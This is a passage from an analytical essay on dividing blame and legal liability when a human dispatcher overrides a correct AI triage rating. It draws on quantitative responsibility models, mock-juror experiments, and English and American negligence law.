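If "harm" means a wrong priority, the chief scores 0 on this measure when his policy is compared with having no AI, because even dispatchers who override the AI at every disagreement get no more calls wrong than they did without it. He scores 0.15 when his policy is compared with making the AI's rating binding, because those dispatchers get 20% of calls wrong and a binding rating would get 5% wrong. He may have been right to introduce the AI but wrong to let staff override it so freely.

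To explain a particular error, Qi and colleagues ask whether people working alone would have made it too. If people alone wouldn't have made it, responsibility goes to the AI and to whoever designed its mechanism for asking for help. If they would have, responsibility goes to the human decision-maker if the AI asked for help, and to the AI and the designer if it didn't. Qi and colleagues reason that in this last case a responsible AI should have asked, even though asking would have made no difference.

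They tested the scheme on chest X-rays, with a stronger image model standing in for the doctor and a weaker one as the AI. The system made 158 errors. The scheme assigned two to the "doctor" and 156 to the AI and its designers, including 83 that the "doctor" would also have made.

The scheme gives the wrong answer in the ambulance example. The dispatcher would presumably have made the same mistake without the AI, and the AI didn't ask for help, so the scheme assigns responsibility to the AI and its designers, even though the death would not have happened if she had followed the AI. Qi and colleagues didn't design the scheme for a person who steps in uninvited. One could reverse the test and ask whether the AI working alone would have made the error. It wouldn't have, so the dispatcher and whoever designed the override would be responsible for the death. That result is more sensible, but it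 doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between them.

Qi and colleagues also object that, under Shapley values, people can receive more blame just because they contribute more to a task. This would be a serious problem if a service added up errors over a year, since a dispatcher who took more calls would look worse. It is less serious for a single death, where the calculation can count contributions to the harm instead of to the work.

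### How much the human adds

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure how much a person adds to what the machine has already determined. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's average responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

In the ambulance example, Z is the final priority and Y is the AI's rating. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final priority, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the AI's rating. If the rating always determines the priority, no uncertainty remains and the human scores 0. If learning the rating doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all, the human scores 1.

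A dispatcher who never overrides therefore scores 0. On the earlier figures for 1,000 calls, one who always follows her own judgement scores 0.78, and one who overrides only on the 40 calls where she is right and the AI is wrong scores 0.24. But a dispatcher who overrode 40 correct ratings, raising half and lowering half, would also score 0.24. One who reversed every rating would score 0, because anyone who knew the AI's rating could predict what she would do. The score measures how unpredictable a person makes the result, not whether she improves it.

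Douer and Meyer find that a person who uses all the information perfectly should have little influence when the machine is much better. In their main example, the human's score falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good at telling the two kinds of case apart. They conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can give a false impression of human control. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test of the model with classification systems of varying quality. The model helped predict how people behaved and how responsible they seemed, once it allowed for some systematic biases.

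A low average responsibility is a poor defence for a particular override. A dispatcher who follows the AI on 999 of 1,000 calls and wrongly overrides it on the other has an average close to 0, but that override may have killed someone. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that the average can't be used for a single past event and propose two other measures.

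One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities she should have reached using everything she knew with those she would have reached from the machine alone and from her own observations alone. The other measures how reasonable her action was:

reasonableness = e^U(action chosen) / e^U(best action)

U is the expected value of an action given what she knew, so the best available action scores 1.

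The worked example closely resembles the ambulance example. A system correctly raises an alert, and a person rejects it. The alert alone implies a 72% chance of danger, but what the person has seen implies only 1%. Together they imply about 8%. The person supplied 79% of the information, and rejecting the alert scores 1 for reasonableness, even though it led to harm. A person can therefore contribute a lot to a bad outcome while making a perfectly sensible decision.

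The dispatcher does much worse if she knows only that she and the AI disagree. Her own impression should supply about a quarter of the information. If a missed emergency counts as −20 and a needless dispatch as −1, she scores almost exactly 0 for reasonableness when she lowers the rating. But this score depends on the units. If the two harms count as −0.2 and −0.01, a missed emergency is still 20 times as bad as a needless dispatch, but her score rises to 0.85. Investigators can use the measure to tell which action was better, but they should give little weight to how far below 1 the other action scores.

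### What investigators have to supply

The methods need very different information, and some of it is much easier to find than the rest.

| Measure | What it needs | Where the ambulance service would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | Which changes would have prevented the death | Call recording, ambulance positions, medical evidence |
| Degree of blame | The same, plus the beliefs the person had or should have had | Accuracy figures, training records, a judgement about what she ought to have known |
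| Shapley value | A list of people and a score for every group of them | A decision about whom to count, estimates of what prevention would have cost |
| Blameworthiness of a system | Error rates and costs under two arrangements | Records from before the launch, or a trial |
| Average human contribution | How often each final priority follows each AI rating | Software logs from a period when the AI and staff habits were stable |
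| Reasonableness of one action | The person's evidence and the value of each outcome | Call recording, accuracy figures, an agreed scale of harms |

Only the average human contribution comes almost entirely from records. It is also the measure that says least about blame.

### Duty and fairness

Influence and expectations don't settle who deserves criticism. Suppose two dispatchers lower the same rating on the same evidence, but one has permission and the other has been told the rating is binding. They have the same influence on the outcome and the same reasons to expect it, so the formulas above give them the same scores, even though only one broke a rule. The scores also stay the same if the service punishes one dispatcher for something all her colleagues do. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge part of this gap. Their measure includes only expected effects and costs, while the law may also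 consider how far someone departed from a legal norm.

The formulas can include duties through their inputs. A calculation of the degree of blame can use what the dispatcher should have believed, and Halpern's later work allows a model to account for which conduct is normal. But someone must first decide what she should have believed and whether the chief had a duty to tell her. Those decisions settle much of the moral dispute, and the calculation only works out what follows from them.

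That can still expose an inconsistent defence. If the chief says his policy was very unlikely to kill this particular patient, he can't also defend it by the number of lives he expected it to save each year, because it was also very unlikely to save any particular patient.

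## How observers and mock jurors assign blame

After a real death, relatives, managers, reporters and perhaps jurors will decide what the dispatcher should have believed and what the chief owed her, and few of them will use a formula. Researchers study such judgments by giving people short invented cases and asking who is to blame. In most of these cases, a machine makes a mistake and a person fails to correct it. In a few, a person overrides a machine that was right, and observers put much more of the blame on the person.

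### Overriding a car on a safe course

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars with a main driver and a second driver who can override the first. Either driver can be a person or software. In the version closest to the ambulance example, a self-driving car carries a passenger, Hank, along a mountain road. A man is walking in the left lane, and the right lane is clear. The car is keeping to the right lane, where it would hurt nobody, until Hank overrides it and it swerves left and kills the man. The researchers call this a bad intervention.

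In a missed intervention, the car's brakes have failed, the man is in its lane and the other lane is empty. The car stays in its lane, Hank doesn't override it, and the man dies.

In the first study, 786 US residents recruited online each read about a bad intervention and a missed one for one pairing of drivers. They rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, both on a 100-point scale. Answers to the two questions were similar, so the researchers combined them. The table gives the average ratings.

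| Main driver | Second driver | Bad intervention: main driver | Bad intervention: second driver | Missed intervention: main driver | Missed intervention: second driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Person | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Person | Software | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Person | Person | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Software | Software | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

When Hank overrode a car that was right, participants rated his blame at 87 and the car's at 16. They blamed a person who overrode another person, and software that overrode a person, nearly as much. They judged by who had turned a safe course into a fatal one. On this evidence, observers would blame the dispatcher about as much for overriding an equally good colleague as for overriding an AI.

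A second study, with 779 people, asked some participants about the car and others about the company that made it. They rated Hank's blame for the bad intervention at 83, and the car's or company's at 22. When a person swerved an ordinary car into the pedestrian, participants still gave the car or its maker 18, so they hardly blamed the company for fitting an override that let Hank kill someone. Of the parties in these experiments, the company is the most like the operations chief, but the match isn't very close, because the company sold Hank a car and did not employ him, train him or tell him when to intervene.

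Participants divided the blame more evenly for missed interventions, because both drivers had made a mistake. Hank's blame score was 73 and the car's was 57, which is lower than software's score when it shared the driving with other software. For the published version, Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) also rewrote the missed interventions as realistic news articles and showed them to 2,000 people representative of the US population. These people blamed the human more than the machine by less than 3 points, compared with about 17 in the first study, which suggests that the leniency towards machines may be slight. The researchers did not repeat the bad interventions with that sample, so the result most relevant to the dispatcher comes only from online volunteers in 2017.

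In the first study, Hank's blame rating was 87 for wrongly overriding the car and 73 for wrongly leaving it alone, although one man died in each case. Someone who wanted only to save lives would override whenever the car was more likely to be wrong than right, but someone who wanted only to avoid blame would wait until the chance that the car was wrong reached about 54% (87 divided by the sum of 87 and 73). The difference in blame therefore gives people a slight incentive to leave the machine alone, at least when both mistakes are equally harmful.

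The high rating for Hank may partly reflect how little the vignette tells readers about him. They learn that the car will kill the man if Hank overrides it, but not what Hank saw or why he overrode it. Many may have assumed he was reckless or even meant to kill. The result applies much better to a dispatcher who lowers a rating out of spite than to one who lowers it after hearing the patient chatting.

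Observers may also judge an override more mildly when somebody was in danger either way. In a third study, with 973 people, the car was about to kill one pedestrian and the override killed five instead. Participants gave Hank only 38 and the car, company or programmer 28. The dispatcher's decision also affected a second patient, who got the ambulance first. A juror who hears about that patient may judge the dispatcher less harshly than one who hears only about the death, though the dispatcher did not knowingly trade one life for five.

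### Radiologists who reject a correct alert

Experiments about radiologists come closer to the ambulance example, because the person who disagrees with the AI is a professional exercising judgement. The AI's finding is only advice, so "override" again loosely means rejecting it. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

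The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In the brain case, the share who sided with the patient was as follows.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

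The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had been right. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a radiologist who gets an alert has more reason to look again than one who doesn't. But participants also knew that the alert was correct, and the radiologist didn't, so outcome bias may have made them harsher. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking some participants to judge the radiologist before telling them whether there was any bleeding.

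Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient, but the drop from 50% to 33% comes from a case in which the radiologist agreed with the AI, so it doesn't measure how much the same information would help someone who overrode it. Bernstein thinks it does help. He suggests that people tend to imagine AI is never wrong, and says they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they learn it makes mistakes.

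The error rate jurors hear could greatly affect whom they blame. If the ambulance service's AI is right on 95% of calls but half of its urgent ratings are false alarms, the chief's lawyer could truthfully quote the first figure and the dispatcher's lawyer the second. Neither figure shows whether the dispatcher should have lowered this rating, so a juror who excuses her merely because the AI often gives false alarms is probably being too lenient.

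Bernstein's team then tested whether it matters how the radiologist reached the wrong answer. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, they gave 282 people a case about a 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concludes there is no bleeding. The patient receives a blood-thinning drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

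Some participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had examined it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. Of the 142 participants who read about one examination, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about two. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0002).

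The 52.9% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when nobody mentioned AI, although the samples were different. Examining the scan first may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI. But more than half of the participants still thought the radiologist had failed the patient by missing the bleeding.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the experiment did not investigate why people were more lenient. Perhaps they saw the extra examination as a sign of care. If so, their leniency makes sense, because how carefully someone decided is relevant to blame. But a critic could say that a radiologist who looked twice had two chances to see the bleeding and missed both. An extra step can also be done carelessly. For example, a dispatcher who had to enter her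 own rating before seeing the AI's could tap in the first number that came to mind, and jurors who knew only the procedure might credit her with taking care.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that such judgements give radiologists a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because anyone who disagrees and turns out to be wrong will have it used against them. This caution leads to extra scans and anxiety for patients. A dispatcher with the same fear might not even raise an AI rating that is too low, which is when patients most need her to disagree.

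An earlier experiment suggests that observers also consider what professionals ordinarily do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. But when it recommended unusual care, participants did not judge physicians less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care than for accepting it.

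If the same is true of emergency calls, it matters what other dispatchers would have done without an AI. If every dispatcher learns to treat chest pain as urgent, one who lowers the AI's urgent rating for it departs from both the AI and her profession, so jurors have two reasons to find against her. If the AI had instead rated a sprained ankle urgent for no visible reason, lowering the rating would at least have followed ordinary practice.

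### When the machine was wrong

The other experiments concern the opposite case, in which the AI causes the harm. They don't directly measure how people judge a wrongful override, but they show how the mere availability of an override affects blame. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that observers hold a person more responsible for an AI's mistake if the person could in theory have taken control, even when the person had no time to act.

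In one experiment described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerves into traffic in 2035 and severely injures two people. Half were told that the car had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. Participants rated on seven-point scales how responsible the owner was, how much criticism and punishment he deserved, and how angry they felt. They condemned him more when the car had a manual mode. In both versions they thought the manufacturer was more liable than the owner, but less so when the car had a manual mode.

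The pattern was the same in other fields. Participants read about a robot surgeon that mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI radiologist that missed a cancer, and an investment robot that lost a widow's savings. In each case, when the system had a manual mode, participants shifted some of the blame from the manufacturer or hospital to the person who could have used that mode.

A further survey of 454 Americans explored why. In the scenario, an autonomous car injured a child, and participants were told that the AI was either as likely to err as a human driver or less likely. When the car had a manual mode, participants were more inclined to think that the person had caused the accident and could have prevented it. Both beliefs were associated with more blame.

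The experiments didn't include anyone who used the manual mode, but the same two beliefs should count even more against someone who did. The owner of the autonomous car never took control, so observers had to imagine him taking over in time and steering better than the software. They need to imagine much less about the dispatcher, because she changed the rating herself and the patient would have lived if she had done nothing. We should therefore expect observers to blame her more than an employee who had an override but didn't use it, and Hank's rating of 87 fits that prediction.

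The power to override the AI can thus expose staff to blame whatever they do. People will say that they could have stepped in if they leave a wrong decision alone, and that they should not have interfered if they override a correct one. The chief may be in a better position, because giving staff this power seems to reduce how much people blame the organisation when the AI errs. That gives him an interest in keeping the override that has nothing to do with patients, though it doesn't mean he kept it for this reason.

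People also seem reluctant to let a machine share a person's responsibility. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* summarises research on teams that make a morally serious mistake when it is unclear who was responsible. Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another person, even when they were judging themselves and could have blamed the AI. They seem to have thought that the AI had little freedom to act otherwise, so only the human had a real choice. The dispatcher's responsibility is less ambiguous, so people would have even less reason to shift blame from her to the machine.

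Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked 1,153 people across three studies about harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants blamed both the developers and the users heavily. Simple explanations of the AI's decision did not change how much they blamed anyone, unless the explanation revealed discrimination, which made them blame the developers and users more. If people judge overrides similarly, showing the dispatcher the AI's reasons would not by itself protect her or the chief from criticism. But nobody in these studies had rejected a correct explanation, and a dispatcher who had read "possible heart attack" on her screen might look worse than one who had seen only "urgent".

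### What managers think

Managers often decide what happens to an employee long before a court does, and they disagree about who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. A 2026 survey by the Wharton business school asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a consequential error. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter chose the employee using it, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About a tenth chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

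*AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, identifies the survey as *The Adaptive Advantage* and describes how the respondents' companies use AI. In 48% of cases, managers let AI do the work but require a person to approve it first. Another 35% use AI for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act by itself under monitoring or spot checks. Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the study, says that when he asks senior executives who would be responsible, they most often answer that they have never thought about it.

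The split would probably look different for a wrongful override, because an employee who overrides a correct AI can't blame the machine, as they could if the AI had made the mistake. More of the managers surveyed might therefore choose the employee. The employee's manager in the survey also may not be the senior person who decided to use the AI, and the survey has no question about what that manager had done wrong. The same quarter of responses would cover both a manager who never set any rules and one who set sensible rules that the employee ignored.

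Even so, the disagreement is bad for the dispatcher. If four managers would investigate the same incident with different ideas of who is responsible, what happens to her may depend on which of them gets the case. Korst's remark suggests that many organisations won't decide who is responsible until someone has been hurt, when the harm itself will influence their answer.

### How far the experiments apply

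Mock jurors read a few paragraphs and answer alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Any of these differences could weaken or strengthen the effects. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment with one and two readings can't predict real outcomes. Invented cases are still useful for research because, as Penn State explains, most malpractice claims end in private settlements and the ones that reach court take years.

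Awad and Levine defend their use of invented cases by noting that people's imagined and real behaviour differ mainly when they predict their own actions. Judgements about strangers may carry over better to real cases. They also acknowledge that real reports contain more upsetting details, and that newspapers and community leaders shape public opinion. For example, a recording of the dispatcher sounding bored while the patient's daughter pleads for help might affect jurors more than any figure for the AI's accuracy.

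The way researchers ask about blame also affects the answer. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo studied how people assign blame for real wrongs involving AI when they see the AI as having a humanlike mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* explains that participants who had to divide the blame among the parties gave the company less when they saw the AI this way. When participants rated each party separately, the company's rating didn't fall. A survey that makes people divide 100 points therefore makes them treat one party's guilt as reducing another's, which they might not otherwise do. Awad and colleagues avoided this by using separate ratings for each driver, and in their missed-intervention cases the two ratings often add up to well over 100.

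The biggest gap is that few of the experiments include a senior figure. Some include manufacturers and hospitals, but no participant reads about a chief who compared the AI with his staff and then set the terms on which they could override it. A study of the ambulance example could fill this gap by varying five things.

| What to vary | Versions | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher's reason | She heard the patient chatting; she had a hunch; she resented the AI | Whether people blame poor judgement or any override that ends badly |
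| The terms of the AI's rating | Advice; default; binding | Whether breaking a rule adds to the blame |
| The chief's conduct | He tested and trained his staff; he gave them an open override without testing it; he let them go without practice | Whether people distinguish too much authority from too much automation |
| The ending | The patient dies; recovers; participants don't find out | How much of the blame is due to outcome bias |
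| The source of the first rating | The AI; an equally accurate colleague | Whether it matters that she overrode a machine |

These versions can be combined in 162 ways. Awad and Levine aimed for at least 100 participants per condition, which would mean 16,200 people here. A researcher with less money could start with the dispatcher's reason and the chief's conduct, which give nine combinations and need about 900 people. Participants should rate the dispatcher, the chief, the supervisor and the developer separately, and be able to say that nobody was to blame.

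The results could show which of the competing views people hold. If they think a reasonable mistake excuses everyone, both the dispatcher and a careful chief should get low blame ratings when she heard the patient chatting, even if the patient died. If they think the chief left staff too much authority, his rating should rise when he gave them an open override without testing it. The dispatcher's rating might then fall, or it might stay the same because people think two parties can both be fully to blame. Repeating the study with dispatchers and their managers would also be useful, because they know how little time there is on a call.

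### Why people's blame does not settle who deserves it

Even if such a study found that 80% of people blame the dispatcher and not the chief, those people could still be wrong. Existing experiments suggest that people sometimes assign blame in ways they could not defend. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, participants also judged a passenger in a fully automated car who could not control it. They gave him ratings of about 30 when the car swerved into a pedestrian and 33 when it failed to avoid one. Yet *Not in Control, but Liable?* notes that ethical and legal analyses often hold that people should not be held responsible for harm beyond their control.

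Participants may have thought that the passenger accepted some responsibility by getting into the car, as Awad and colleagues suggest. Or they may simply have avoided the bottom of the scale. The results of the manual-mode experiments are harder to dismiss. A person who had no time to use the controls had no real chance to prevent the crash, so the presence of controls should not increase that person's blame.

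Surveys may still be relevant to ethics. Philosophers rely on their own reactions to examples, such as the explosion caused by a harmless-looking switch, and there is no reason to trust only theirs. If people from many backgrounds excuse a dispatcher who heard the patient chatting and condemn one who acted out of spite, that is some evidence that the distinction is sound. The evidence is stronger if people still accept the distinction after thinking about it. Most of the students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count, although outcomes had affected their own ratings. Researchers could ask the same question of people who blame someone for an unusable manual mode. Many would probably withdraw their judgement, but they might well stand by their leniency towards a radiologist who examined the scan twice.

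Blame can also help investigators even when it is mistaken. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that institutions should treat public blame of AI systems as a sign of where something failed. For example, if people complain that they don't understand a system, it may not be transparent enough, and if they complain that it overruled them, it may have taken too much authority from staff. Killoran and Park want investigators to trace such complaints to the people who designed and deployed the system.

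What people say when they blame an employee can also show an investigator what else to examine. A family that asks "why was she allowed to change it?" is asking about the chief's policy, even if they are angry with the dispatcher. A colleague who says "we all ignore that thing at night" has given the investigator a reason to check the false alarms and the staffing. The experiments suggest that an investigator will have to pursue these questions deliberately, because most observers will already have blamed someone.

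## How the law divides liability

The patient's family can win compensation without proving whether the dispatcher or the operations chief was more to blame. They must show that someone carelessly broke a duty to the patient and so caused the death, or that a defective product caused it. The ambulance service employs both the dispatcher and the chief, and will normally pay for the carelessness of either. The table below lists four routes to compensation. Schweikart (2021) considers all of them for harm involving medical AI except the organisation's own negligence.

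| Route | Who pays | What the family must prove | Prospects in the ambulance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Dispatcher | She took less care than a competent dispatcher would, and this caused the death | Depends on what she heard |
| Vicarious liability | Ambulance service | The same, and that she was doing her job | Good if she was negligent |
| The organisation's own negligence | Ambulance service | It planned, trained or supervised badly, and doing better would have saved the patient | Good if the chief never checked the overrides |
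| Product liability | Developer | The product was defective, and the defect caused the death | Poor for the rating, which was right; better for a badly designed override |

Emergency services are open to such claims only in some jurisdictions. In England, they owe the patient a duty of care once they accept the call. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld damages against the London Ambulance Service after an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack. Statutes in many American states protect public emergency services from claims for ordinary carelessness.

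### What a reasonable dispatcher would have done

English courts compare a defendant with a reasonably competent person doing the same work. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) explains that the courts do not adjust this standard to the defendant's own experience. A recruit who has never rated a call without the AI must still do as well as a competent dispatcher. She can therefore be legally negligent even if the chief is to blame for how little she knew.

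The leading case on professional negligence is *Bolam* (1957). A patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after staff gave him neither relaxant drugs nor manual restraint. He lost because responsible doctors disagreed about those precautions, and a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that some responsible doctors accept. Since *Bolitho* (1997), the professional opinion supporting the practice must also have a logical basis.

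The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on AI and English liability law in July 2026. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), *Bolam* still applies, and courts will need expert evidence about what a reasonable professional should have done. The dispatcher's lawyer would look for experienced dispatchers willing to say they too would have lowered the rating after hearing the patient chat.

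American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which someone is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Berz notes that the formula is not part of English law, though it makes explicit how English judges already weigh risks.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same dispatcher. The earlier calculation counted a missed emergency as a loss of 20 units and a needless dispatch as a loss of one. After she heard the patient chatting, the chance that the call was urgent was still about 44%, so the expected loss was 0.56 units if she left the rating alone and 8.8 if she lowered it. She was therefore careless by Hand's formula, but not under *Bolam* if a responsible body of dispatchers would also have lowered the rating.

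An English judge could still reject those dispatchers' opinion as illogical. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999), in which a small chance of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient for available diagnostic tests. A dispatcher who lowers an urgent rating because a patient can talk could be criticised on the same ground.

The family must also prove on the balance of probabilities that the downgrade caused the death. If a faster ambulance would have given the patient only a 40% chance of survival, an English claim for the death would normally fail, however careless the dispatcher was. The AI's correct rating helps the family show that the call was urgent, but not that treatment would have worked.

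### Whether the AI's better record raises the standard

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) predicts that American malpractice law will require diagnostic AI once it is demonstrably better than doctors. A hospital that relied only on its doctors would then fall below the standard of care whenever they made a mistake the AI would probably have avoided.

How soon this happens would depend on the state. Some states judge doctors by the ordinary test of reasonableness, so a hospital there would have to adopt the better system quickly unless it was very expensive. Others still accept a doctor's defence that she followed custom, so the legal pressure to adopt the AI would grow only as its use became common. American law also protects doctors who follow a respectable minority view, but Froomkin and colleagues think this would not help doctors who simply refused to modernise.

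They argue that if the AI alone significantly outperforms the doctor, a doctor who overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk", and so does her employer. A doctor who follows it is safer from liability than before, because she is meeting the professional standard even when the AI is wrong. The gap between the chief's figures of 95% and 80% is the kind they have in mind.

They do not want this result, because doctors who always defer would lose their skills, and later systems would be trained increasingly on decisions that an AI had already shaped, which could hide its mistakes. They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. They accept that this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the doctor and the machine, and that courts would need new rules for doctors who override the machine.

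Even on their account, a doctor who followed a plainly ludicrous AI diagnosis would be negligent, and a doctor who believes the AI has made an error has a duty to step in. But they also suggest that most doctors should ethically rely on a much better AI even when they think their own diagnosis is superior. This advice conflicts with the duty to step in unless that duty covers only clear mistakes of the kind Raz described, such as an AI mixing up two callers.

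Berz argues that in English law, doctors have no duty to follow an AI just because it performs better on average. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor on a particular patient, and it may do worse for people under-represented in its training data. She thinks a duty could arise only if the AI's use is lawful and suits the case, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation. Even then, a doctor who departed from the recommendation would not automatically be negligent, but would have to give a reasoned explanation.

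Her point about averages doesn't fully support her conclusion. Courts already give weight to clinical guidelines, which rest largely on average results, and nobody expects a patient to prove that a recommended drug would have suited the particular doctor's abilities. Her point about under-represented patients is stronger because it gives a doctor a specific reason to doubt the AI. Her condition that the recommendation be intelligible is also reasonable, because a dispatcher who was shown no reasons for a recommendation has less to explain after overriding it.

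On Berz's account, the chief's comparison alone would not be enough to support the ambulance AI. His figures show that the AI did well in his service, but they are not an endorsement by an independent professional body. The chief could strengthen the case against a dispatcher who overrides the AI if he published its limits and got its use into professional guidance.

No reported decision up to late 2026 appears to hold a professional negligent for rejecting an AI's correct output. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few disputes over harm from AI have reached the courts. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce's statement accepts that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. Extending that liability to professionals who ignore the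 AI's answer would be a small change, but a court would still have to ask what competent colleagues do when they disagree with the AI.

### Why the employer usually pays

If the dispatcher was negligent, the family can sue the service without proving that the service did anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, which American lawyers call respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The usual justifications are that the employer benefits from the work, controls how staff do it, and can insure against their mistakes. A more practical reason is that a dispatcher probably could not pay the damages for a death, so the family would gain little by suing her alone.

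An employee who breaks a rule is usually still acting within her job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company was liable for a driver who had pulled across a rival's bus, although it had forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses. A dispatcher who lowers a binding rating is likewise doing the service's work in a forbidden way. The service would have a better defence if she had recognised the caller as an enemy and lowered the rating to harm him.

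English law in principle lets an employer recover from an employee the damages it has paid for the employee's negligence. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same company, and the House of Lords allowed the company to recover from the son what it had paid the father. Insurers had brought the claim in the company's name, and after protests they agreed not to bring others like it unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The dispatcher may lose her job, and in a serious case prosecutors may charge her, as they did the Japanese controllers, but she will rarely pay the damages.

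Under vicarious liability, the court therefore does not need to divide fault between the dispatcher and the chief. The service would pay the same amount whether she was 80% at fault and he was 20%, or the reverse. The division does matter for discipline and for professional regulators, who apply their own rules.

If the dispatcher made a reasonable mistake and the chief had tested and trained his staff properly, nobody was negligent. The family then gets nothing unless the product was defective, even though the AI was right.

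### The organisation's own negligence

A service can also itself be negligent in how it sets up the work. This claim is useful when the dispatcher did as well as anyone could with her training. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, wants courts to hold organisations negligent if they make a person oversee an AI without designing the job around what people can do. Organisations would have to train staff on how the AI fails as well as how it works, and slow them down where haste is dangerous. Htin's example is a sentencing system in which judges enter their reasoning before they see the risk score.

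This proposal to change the law is mostly about people who trust an AI too much. Training that teaches only scepticism could make wrong overrides more common, so dispatchers would need to practise with the AI's correct ratings as well as its mistakes.

Hand's formula is easier to apply to the chief than to the dispatcher, because the chief had months to consider precautions. Suppose, as before, that the service takes 20,000 calls a year and that wrong downgrades kill one patient in every 10,000 calls. The chief should then expect two deaths a year. Suppose also that a colleague could check each downgrade for £50,000 a year, and that this would prevent one of those deaths. If a life counts as £2 million, the check is worth 40 times what it costs. A fair calculation would also subtract the harm to patients who wait while the colleague listens, but that harm would have to be very large to justify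 not having the check.

Poor records may also count against the service. Berz argues that courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. If the service cannot produce a record of what its screen showed the dispatcher, a judge may infer that the record would have helped the family.

Some services cannot avoid liability by blaming an outside supplier. Clyde & Co report that National Health Service trusts using AI will have a non-delegable duty of care, so a trust remains liable for careless treatment even if it gave the task to someone else.

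### The developer and a badly designed override

A claim against the developer has an obvious weakness, because the AI gave the right rating. The family would have to argue that the override was a defective part of the product. It might be defective if, for example, one click lowered an urgent rating without any warning and the button sat next to the one for closing the call.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design, which show what the family would need to prove. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. In both, the jury must judge by what was technically possible when the company made the product. A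 confirmation step has been possible for decades, so the developer would do better to argue that it would have delayed urgent corrections, or that the chief had switched it off.

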